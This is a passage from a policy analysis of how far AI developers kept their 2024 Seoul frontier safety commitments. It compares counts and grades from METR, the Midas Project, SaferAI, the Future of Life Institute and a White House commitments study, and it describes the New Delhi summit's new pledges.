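IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. In March 2025 METR left their documents out of its count, mentioning them in a footnote as similar texts published in response to the Seoul commitments. METR later explained the IBM decision in its index, saying the company had summarised existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". That is a reasonable reading of the Seoul text, which is about severe risks. But METR was less strict with Cohere, whose framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as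 insecure code and discriminatory outputs. A stricter count would exclude Cohere, while a more lenient one would add IBM and Samsung.

The record after December 2025 is less complete. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Four date from February to May 2026, and the latest, version 3.4, has no date. xAI has also kept publishing. METR's count from the end of 2025 is the latest dated evidence on the eight companies without a qualifying framework. Laws in California and the EU have since given large developers new reasons to write frameworks, so one of the eight may have published one during 2026.

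### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, released the Seoul Commitment Tracker on the first day of the Paris summit. It covers the original sixteen signatories and, according to the Midas Project's home page, measures their progress on "five key components" of the promise. The home page does not list the components. They may be paragraphs I to V of the Seoul text, which cover assessing and managing risk, but this is a guess.

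Each company receives a verdict on whether it fulfilled the promise fully, partly or not at all, and a letter grade from A to F for the quality of its policy. A company could therefore fulfil every component of the promise and still get a poor grade.

The Midas Project (2025) reported in a press release on 19 February that six of the sixteen signatories had fulfilled every component. The ten that had not included Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The ITU, a UN agency, cites the tracker in its governance report and says that four of the ten had partly complied and six had fallen short.

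Of the sixteen companies, six received full verdicts, four received partial ones and six failed. Ten companies (62.5%) therefore did at least some of what they promised, and ten did not do all of it, because the four partial cases belong to both groups. A headline writer could truthfully report either that most companies had complied at least in part or that most had failed to comply in full.

Neither the press release nor the ITU names the six that fell short. METR's list omits six of the original sixteen: IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. These are probably the same companies, though the match in numbers does not prove it.

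Midas also credited many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. Its main criticism, which applied to every company, was that the risk thresholds were vague and left too much out.

That criticism is hard to reconcile with the six verdicts of "fulfilled", since paragraph II calls for thresholds specific enough to test. "Fulfilled" must therefore mean roughly that a company had written something under each heading. This is a fair test of whether a document is complete, but a company could pass it without meeting the Seoul standard for thresholds.

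### Why the counts differ

Published figures for compliance range from about a third of the signatories to three-quarters. They differ mainly because the counts were made on different dates, included different companies and set different requirements for passing.

| Date | Companies counted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Original sixteen | Framework published | 3 of 16 (19%) |
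| End of December 2024 | Original sixteen | Framework published | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 10 February 2025 | Original sixteen | Framework published, drafts excluded | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| 10 February 2025 | Original sixteen | Framework published, drafts included | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| February 2025 | Original sixteen | Every component of the Midas tracker | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |
| March 2025 | Original sixteen | Any document answering the promise, including IBM's and Samsung's | 12 of 16 (75%) |
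| December 2025 | All twenty | Framework on METR's list | 12 of 20 (60%) |

In the six weeks before the deadline, from the end of December 2024 to 10 February 2025, the share of the original sixteen signatories with a framework rose from a quarter to well over half. It then stopped rising. METR listed the same twelve companies as having frameworks in December 2025 as it had in March. Several companies revised their frameworks between those dates, but no signatory published its first.

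Including the four late signatories lowers the share with a framework only slightly, from ten of sixteen (62.5%) to twelve of twenty (60%), because two of the four, Magic and Nvidia, had frameworks and the other two did not. METR's count of twelve includes Magic and Nvidia, so dividing it by the original sixteen gives 75% and overstates the share of those sixteen that had a framework.

This is one problem with the claim that twelve of the sixteen had published frameworks by December 2024, and the dates also rule it out. Among the original sixteen, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver had a framework by then. Magic, which had not yet signed, would make five. The claim may be METR's figure with the wrong year and the wrong group of companies. Twelve of sixteen is defensible only for March 2025 or later, and only if IBM's and Samsung's documents count.

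The results depend most on what a company has to do to pass. Three of the common elements METR looked for in each framework correspond to firm promises in the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities (paragraph II), conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development (both paragraph IV). In March 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had dangerous-capability thresholds. Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's did not, although the Seoul text allows thresholds based on something other than capabilities. Eight frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development.

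Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three elements. Six of the original sixteen signatories (37.5%) also passed the Midas test, but they cannot be the same six, because Midas marked Meta down. By December 2025 xAI had added conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia for halting development, but neither framework had all three elements, so the total stayed at six.

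All of these figures describe documents rather than conduct.

### xAI's draft and its missed deadline

xAI met the Paris deadline with a document that barely committed it to anything. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) has the word "draft" across its first page and applies only to future models "not currently in development". Grok, the chatbot that the public was already using, fell outside it. The draft describes thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, and METR found in it no conditions for halting either deployment or development. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

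xAI's three-month deadline, counted from 10 February, passed on 10 May without an update. The Midas Project noticed, and the press picked up the story. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the lapse four days later and added that the draft had failed to explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards. The article places the draft's release at "the AI Seoul Summit in February", confusing the Seoul summit with the Paris one. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, and xAI released the draft nine months later, on the day the Paris summit opened. The error makes xAI look early, when it released the draft on the last possible day.

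xAI released Grok 4 in July without any safety reports, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The company's only published framework at the time was the draft, which would not have covered Grok 4 if work on the model had begun before 10 February.

The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline. It drops the draft's restriction to future models and names Grok as an example of what it covers. The commitment itself changed less, with procedures that "could be used" in the draft becoming ones that xAI "may utilize". According to METR's comparison, the August version added conditions for halting deployment and provisions on accountability, but METR no longer listed xAI among the companies that specify when and how often they will test their models.

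xAI replaced that framework four months later. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, declares that it complies with California's new law on frontier AI, which took effect two days afterwards. A further version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

Whether xAI kept its Seoul promise depends on whether its draft counts. The Seoul text requires signatories to set out thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches one, and xAI's draft postponed both by excluding every existing model. The text does not require a final document, though, and publishing an early version for comment can be good practice. xAI could not reasonably claim to have published the framework it promised until August 2025, about six months late. No official was responsible for tracking the date it missed in May, and few people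 outside the company would have known about it without the Midas Project.

### The Chinese signatories and others without a framework

In late 2025 METR's list had no framework from the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, and no public explanation from the companies turned up. In a 2025 survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked Seoul signatories to pick the status of their framework from a list that began with "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). The question was about each company's progress, so an answer would not have revealed why a company had published nothing.

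In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu.ai a failing grade but cautioned that self-governance and information-sharing were much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on voluntary policies.

Since August 2023, Chinese providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Chinese authorities may therefore know more about Zhipu.ai's models than some Western governments know about models built in their own countries. In November 2025, a government-affiliated research institute reported that it had evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen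 and rated two of them high risk.

But these rules differ in scope from the Seoul promise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that little of it is aimed at preventing catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require developers to write frameworks like those promised at Seoul. A security assessment filed with a regulator also does not show the public at what level of risk a company would stop developing or deploying a model.

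Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, also signed AI safety commitments at home in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the first version closely resembled the Seoul commitments, with similar language on red-teaming and on being open about what models can do. The pledges Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing models before release and throughout their use, and fixing vulnerabilities. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that had not signed at Seoul. In July 2025, it worked with the social enterprise Concordia AI to publish a framework as a template for developers, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI could have used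 that text as a starting point for their own frameworks.

Nationality explains only part of the pattern. Three signatories from outside China also had neither a framework nor a related document like IBM's or Samsung's: Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI, the only signatory from France, which hosted the summit where the frameworks were due. G42, also from the Emirates, published on time. The six signatories with neither document could have published a short statement arguing that their models were not yet frontier AI as the Seoul text defines it. Magic published its policy before it signed the commitments, and said it would develop detailed tests before releasing a frontier model.

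### How far to trust the tracker

When Johnston released the tracker, he told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out, and he invited corrections. He said that compliance and quality were both much worse than he had hoped, and that the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were.

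The Midas Project publicly presses companies to change course, and most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. It might therefore grade harshly, and readers cannot easily check the letter grades because the press release does not explain what separates a B- from a C. The verdicts on fulfilment are better supported. Midas credited ten companies with at least partial fulfilment, and METR's list, which was compiled separately and grades no one, also includes ten original signatories.

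Johnston intended to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies, but there is little sign that this lasted. The Midas Project's home page still describes sixteen signatories and a deadline that "has now arrived", and omits the four companies that joined in February 2025. That version of the page already promotes the group's later campaign over OpenAI's restructuring. The group seems to have shifted its attention to a broader dashboard called Watchtower. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the group's own newsletter, Model Republic, describes Watchtower as following changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. The tracker's figures are best read as a snapshot from February 2025, before xAI finished its framework and OpenAI replaced its beta.

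Judged by the four questions, the tracker is a scorecard. Nobody gave the Midas Project a mandate, but it had criteria, which were clearer for the verdicts than for the grades. It examined all sixteen original signatories, though not the four that joined later, and published its findings. No summit had done these last two things by February 2025.

The ITU, a UN agency, then repeated the results in its 2025 governance report, which states that "only six firms had fully met the commitments" and treats the figures as a sign of uneven engagement by companies. The report attributes the figures to a civil society tracker but doesn't name the Midas Project or include Johnston's warning. The quoted wording also overstates the evidence. The Midas Project had checked whether companies publicly fulfilled five components of a promise to write policies. The commitments also include carrying out those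 policies, and nobody had checked whether any of the six had done so.

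## How SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded developers

METR's count of twelve frameworks does not measure their quality, so Cohere's counts the same as Anthropic's. Two nonprofits have tried to assess it. At SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the text of all twelve against a long checklist. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on their frameworks and on much else, including how their models behave. Neither group used the Seoul text as its standard, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke its commitments.

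### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Their standard comes from an earlier proposal by SaferAI's Siméon Campos and others, who adapted risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. The study turns that proposal into 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

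- **Risk identification:** how a company finds the dangers it should worry about, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that a model is near the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that both keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object and who audits.

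One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency. A framework could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

The median score was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%.

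The median scores for the four dimensions range only from 16% for risk identification to 21% for risk treatment, but a company that copied the highest-scoring passage on every criterion would get 75% for governance and 39% for analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, whereas some methods for measuring frontier AI risk may not exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for low scores in governance than in analysis and evaluation.

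Among the individual criteria, companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. None scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks before release. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

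The criteria are demanding, and the researchers call them aspirational. Seoul signatories never promised to appoint a chief risk officer, set up an internal audit or state what probability of disaster they would accept, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promise. The researchers defend the criteria by noting that a company could score 54% overall, three times the median, just by adopting what its peers had already written. This is a fair defense, but they admit it has a weakness. On 16 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

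Changing the weights of the four dimensions can change the companies' order but cannot raise any company's score to 50%. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic and G42 would drop from third to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's position deserves particular caution.

### How a promise to stop becomes a score

The criterion closest to paragraph IV of the Seoul text is about pausing. For full marks, a framework must commit the company to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that the required safeguards are in place. The framework must also explain how the company would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

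Four companies scored 50%, the highest mark anyone received:

- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical threshold, but did not cover withdrawing a released model.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but used weaker language about deployment.
- Meta committed to stopping development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, the promise might not apply.
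- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Google DeepMind scored 10% and Cohere zero.

This criterion makes up 3.25% of the overall score, because it is 20% of a group of criteria that makes up 65% of the analysis dimension, which is 25% of the total (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25). A company with a mark of 50% could therefore delete its promise to stop and lose only about 1.6 percentage points overall. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version, before the company rewrote that promise.

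The marks are debatable. The method is supposed to penalise discretionary wording, yet xAI's commitment, which uses the word "may", received the same 50% as OpenAI's, which uses "halt". Meta also received 50%, although the researchers' company summaries praise it as the only developer with both a clear commitment to pause and a clear process for deciding when. Another grader might have given Meta 75% and xAI 25%. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree, and they published the quotations so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

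### Promises too vague to check

The study's finding about vague wording bears more directly on the Seoul commitments than any of its percentages do. Paragraph II of the commitments calls for thresholds that can be tested, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but did not define them.

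Thresholds can be more precise than this. A model would cross one of OpenAI's thresholds, on speeding up AI research, if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Someone with access to the company's records could check this. Google DeepMind once had a similar threshold, which gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so a reviewer would first have to work out which historical rates the company meant.

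Companies have a case for flexibility. The science is young, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues grant that loose wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn, but say that it limits what outsiders can verify. They do not decide which purpose frameworks should serve. At Seoul, however, signatories promised to publish frameworks to demonstrate how they had kept their other commitments, so the frameworks are meant at least in part for outside verification.

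The researchers scored whether a framework describes a process but could not tell whether the process would work, so a company could get a good mark for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. They also took each promise at face value, although xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised. A company with careful private procedures and a short public document would do badly, but the researchers reply that companies ought to document these procedures publicly. Their first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and other documents, but this favoured large companies that publish a lot.

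### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June and organised it into 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The reviewers, mostly academics in machine learning and governance, gave each company a letter grade in the categories that matched their expertise. The institute averaged their grades for each category, then averaged the six categories.

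On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic received a C+ (2.66), OpenAI a C (2.28), Google DeepMind a C (2.01) and Meta a D+ (1.32). The Chinese companies Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI was 0.05 short of a D-. Existential safety was the weakest category, with no grade above D+.

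To assess safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's four dimensions and some of its evidence, but its own reviewers assigned the grades. They gave Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+. Zhipu.ai had not published a framework but received a D-, partly because the reviewers gave it credit for having a safety team. Alibaba Cloud also received a D-, though it had no framework and had not signed the Seoul commitments.

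The index also covers some of what companies have done, which a study of frameworks alone cannot. In the risk assessment category, reviewers looked at tests that companies reported running on their main models. They found that no company had run a controlled experiment to measure how much its main model could help people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use" by staff. This broke no Seoul promise, because companies promised to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

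Compared with the winter 2025 edition, the grades of OpenAI, Zhipu.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, Meta's rose, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same. The two editions are not fully comparable because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Both indicators are in a category where xAI received an F. The reviewers criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

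### Objections to the index

Missing survey responses make the institute's index harder to interpret. The survey has 35 questions and is meant to fill gaps in the public evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu.ai answered it and took the top five places, ahead of the four companies that did not. Answering may raise a grade, because it supplies evidence and is itself one of the indicators, or companies with more to show may be more willing to answer. The published grades are not enough to tell which explanation is right. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

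The institute's own aims are another concern. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries. Some of that advocacy appears in the index, where one indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That indicator measures a company's position on policy rather than how safely it works, but it seems to have had little effect on the grades. Zhipu.ai received a D for information sharing even though its chief executive was the only one of the nine to sign, while Anthropic received a B+ though nobody in its leadership signed.

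Mistral AI told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral releases its model weights, so the businesses that use its models decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The complaint about open source is fair for at least one indicator, which rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do at Seoul.

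SaferAI fixed its weights and published them, so anyone can recalculate its results. The Future of Life Institute's weighting has a different problem. Readers cannot trace how the evidence led to a grade, because the institute let each reviewer decide which indicators mattered most within a category and keeps their individual grades confidential. It published the evidence itself at length. The institute defends its approach as a way to use expert judgement, but admits a tension between discretion and consistency.

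The institute says that it relies on public information, cannot independently verify what companies claim, and has to assume that official reports are true. Max Tegmark, its chair, told Axios that there had been little interest in the survey at first but that it was already influencing discussions inside companies. The replies suggest that some companies care about their grades, but it is much harder to establish whether the grades have made those companies safer.

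### A test of different promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a review of the Seoul commitments because it started from the wording of companies' promises. But it covered a different set, the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and supporting research on society's greatest challenges. None of the eight required companies to publish a safety framework with thresholds.

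The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest with four (13%). The average score was 53%. Apple had made its commitments only five months before the cut-off, while the others had made theirs at least fifteen months before it.

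OpenAI's 83% here is compatible with its 33% from SaferAI because Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, even when other conduct by the company worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Many companies also received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either.

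Developers scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average as 17% in the summary and 23% in the results. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the chart. Readers can find the error because the researchers published every score.

As at Seoul, nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence that they were keeping their promises, so a zero may mean only that a company published none. Wang and colleagues reply that companies should account publicly for their public promises, and that most could disclose more without harming their security or business. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as sufficient evidence and require a report, perhaps after six months. Any signatory could publish a page like the one Wang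 and colleagues cite from Anthropic, which lists the company's voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul, beside what it has done about each.

### How the grades relate to the Seoul paragraphs

| Seoul paragraph | What Stelling and colleagues scored | What the Future of Life Institute considered |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Plans for tests, including methods and frequency | Tests that companies reported running |
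| II. Thresholds | Clarity, numbers and reasoning | Similar points, weighed by reviewers |
| III. Safeguards | Safeguards described in the framework | The same, plus results on safety benchmarks |
| IV. Stopping | One criterion, worth 3.25% | Promises to pause, with no fixed weight |
| V. Investment | Little beyond plans to develop new safeguards | Published safety research and support for outside researchers |
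| VI. Adherence | Named roles, committees and audits | Companies' accounts of their progress; whistleblowing |
| VII. Transparency | Promises to share results | What companies had disclosed |
| VIII. Outsiders' role | Promises of outside tests and audits | Outside tests, and testers' ties to the company |

The White House study contains little about thresholds or stopping, but it covers several of the best practices that the Seoul text lists without a deadline, such as red-teaming, protection against insider threats and rewards for people who report flaws.

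One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index records whether each company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it published a framework and how far it has implemented that framework. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. No other grading came closer to checking paragraph VI of the commitments, but Anthropic's entry relies on the company's own survey answer. The indicator is one of ten in the information-sharing category, so it barely affects the overall grade.

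### Who received a grade

An asterisk marks the companies that signed in February 2025, and a dash means that the company was outside the study.

| Signatory | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Wang and colleagues (White House promises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 67% |
| Google | 20% | C | 77% |
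| Microsoft | 18% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | F | – |
| Nvidia* | 16% | – | 50% |
| Magic* | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | 43% |
| Zhipu.ai | – | D- | – |
| Mistral AI | – | F | – |
| IBM | – | – | 53% |
| Inflection AI | – | – | 37% |
| Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax*, 01.AI* | – | – | – |

All three groups put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, but they disagree about Google and Meta. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail. The other two groups looked beyond frameworks and put Google well ahead. The agreement on the top two is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's dimensions and all three methods reward companies that publish a lot. Public documents alone cannot show whether Anthropic and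 OpenAI are the most careful developers or merely the most forthcoming.

Eight of the graded companies never signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are in the index, and Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI are in the White House study. An industry average from either source therefore includes non-signatories. Four signatories have no grade from any of the three groups, and two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, were not in the Midas Project's tracker either.

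All three exercises are scorecards by the four questions. Each group stated criteria and published its findings. But SaferAI covered only twelve of the twenty signatories, the White House study ten and the index seven, and no government had given any of the groups a mandate. xAI and Mistral AI could therefore ignore the institute's survey without consequence, beyond a possible effect on their grades. The institute also says it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A signatory's home government could ask for that information under paragraph VII.

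## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

Governments had a second chance to check the Seoul commitments at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI had already published lists or grades that a host could have used as a starting point. India instead asked companies for new promises on other subjects. The summit published no review of the Seoul commitments, and its final declaration does not mention them.

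### The declaration

The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the text and lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. More countries joined later, and *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts the number at 92 by the end of April. The declaration has seven themes, from workers' skills to energy efficiency, but frontier AI is not one of them. The text names no earlier summit.

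The nearest wording comes under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", among other things. That phrase could cover safety frameworks, but also watermarks on AI-generated images or a company's code of ethics. Governments identified no particular measures in New Delhi, whereas in Paris they had noted "the voluntary commitments launched" at Bletchley Park and Seoul, which a reader can trace to particular documents.

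Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. This count is a crude measure because "security" covers some of the same dangers. Britain's AISI replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025, and such institutes still test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the New Delhi text also doesn't mention thresholds, safety frameworks or withholding a dangerous model, even in other words.

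The governments of all six countries where the Seoul signatories are based endorsed the New Delhi summit text: Canada, China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Britain also endorsed it. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris, so this was the first summit text since the Seoul deadline that every government with a direct connection to the commitments supported.

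American policy probably ruled out anything stronger than a progress report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech at the summit. But Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the declaration refers several times to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and that by endorsing it the United States may have shown some openness to such cooperation. The United States might have accepted a voluntary progress report on the same terms, but no public record shows that anyone proposed one.

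### The working groups and the programme

India divided the preparatory work among seven working groups, which it called chakras. The one on "Safe and Trusted AI" would have been the natural place to review the Seoul commitments. Its main product was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that any country can adapt, with a voluntary guidance note. Singh and colleagues call the group's proposal an "AI Safety Commons", so it seems the word "safety" was dropped between the proposal and the declaration. The tools could help a government without a large testing institute examine a model itself, but they do not record whether the model's developer has kept its commitments.

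Web searches of Indian government releases, press reports and records of sessions found no official review of the Seoul commitments. The searches did not cover recordings of every session or the working groups' internal papers, so officials may have discussed the commitments without reporting it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) lists the closest item on the programme, a 55-minute session on 17 February about the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, which belongs to a different set of promises from those made at Seoul.

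### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the companies' new promises on 19 February. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) records that the announcement had a fifteen-minute slot, straight after a speech by President Macron, who hosted the previous summit.

The first promise is to help measure how people use AI in the economy. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), a news agency report, gives the most detail. Companies will publish statistics from their usage data "by the next AI Summit", after anonymising, combining and categorising the records. They may do this themselves or contribute to an international effort. The statistics are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and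 education.

Under the second promise, companies will test how well their systems work in more languages and cultures, particularly under-represented ones, and will work with local organisations to develop the tests. The promise has no deadline, and each company chooses the languages, benchmarks and systems. The Indian ministry included this "flexibility" in its own description of the pledge, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the pledge as the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it. The pledge addresses a real problem for people who do not use AI in English, but it is very hard to break, since a company could arguably keep it by testing one model in a few languages of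 its choice.

Singh and colleagues give the number of signatories as thirteen. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them. Four are Indian: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The other seven are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven were among the original sixteen Seoul signatories and had published a safety framework by the Paris deadline. The eleven include none of the eight Seoul signatories that still lacked a framework in December 2025. Even if the two unnamed companies also signed at Seoul, eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories did not join the new commitments.

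Some of those eleven or more companies may have had no reason to join, and at least one, Mistral AI, had a prominent place at the summit anyway. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote about the danger of relying on foreign suppliers who could switch off a customer's AI. Mistral had promised a safety framework at Seoul and was one of the eight companies without one. An organiser with a list of missing frameworks could have asked Mensch about Mistral's.

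| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Use of AI in the economy; performance across languages |
| Signatories | Sixteen, later twenty | Thirteen, at least seven of them also Seoul signatories |
| What companies must publish | A safety framework | Statistics on usage |
| Deadline | The next summit (Paris, February 2025) | The next summit (Geneva, June 2027) for statistics; none for language tests |
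| Limits on developing or releasing models | Stop if safeguards cannot keep risks below thresholds | None |
| What companies may choose | The basis for their thresholds | Languages, benchmarks and systems to test |
| Reporting back | Public updates, with more detail for home governments | Existing channels such as the G7 scheme, according to The Asia Group |
| Named reviewer | None | None |

The reporting arrangement could improve on Seoul, because a common format would let readers compare companies. However, there is little evidence for it. The Asia Group writes only that it is "expected", and the longer news agency report does not mention it. The usage pledge also has a weakness that the Seoul promise to publish did not, because if companies pool their statistics in an international effort, outsiders may be unable to tell which ones contributed.

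The bigger difference is that keeping paragraph IV of the Seoul text might require a company to hold back a finished model. Zhang and colleagues describe that paragraph as putting the prevention of emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. Neither New Delhi pledge requires such a sacrifice, and a company that improves its product in Tamil or Swahili may well gain customers.

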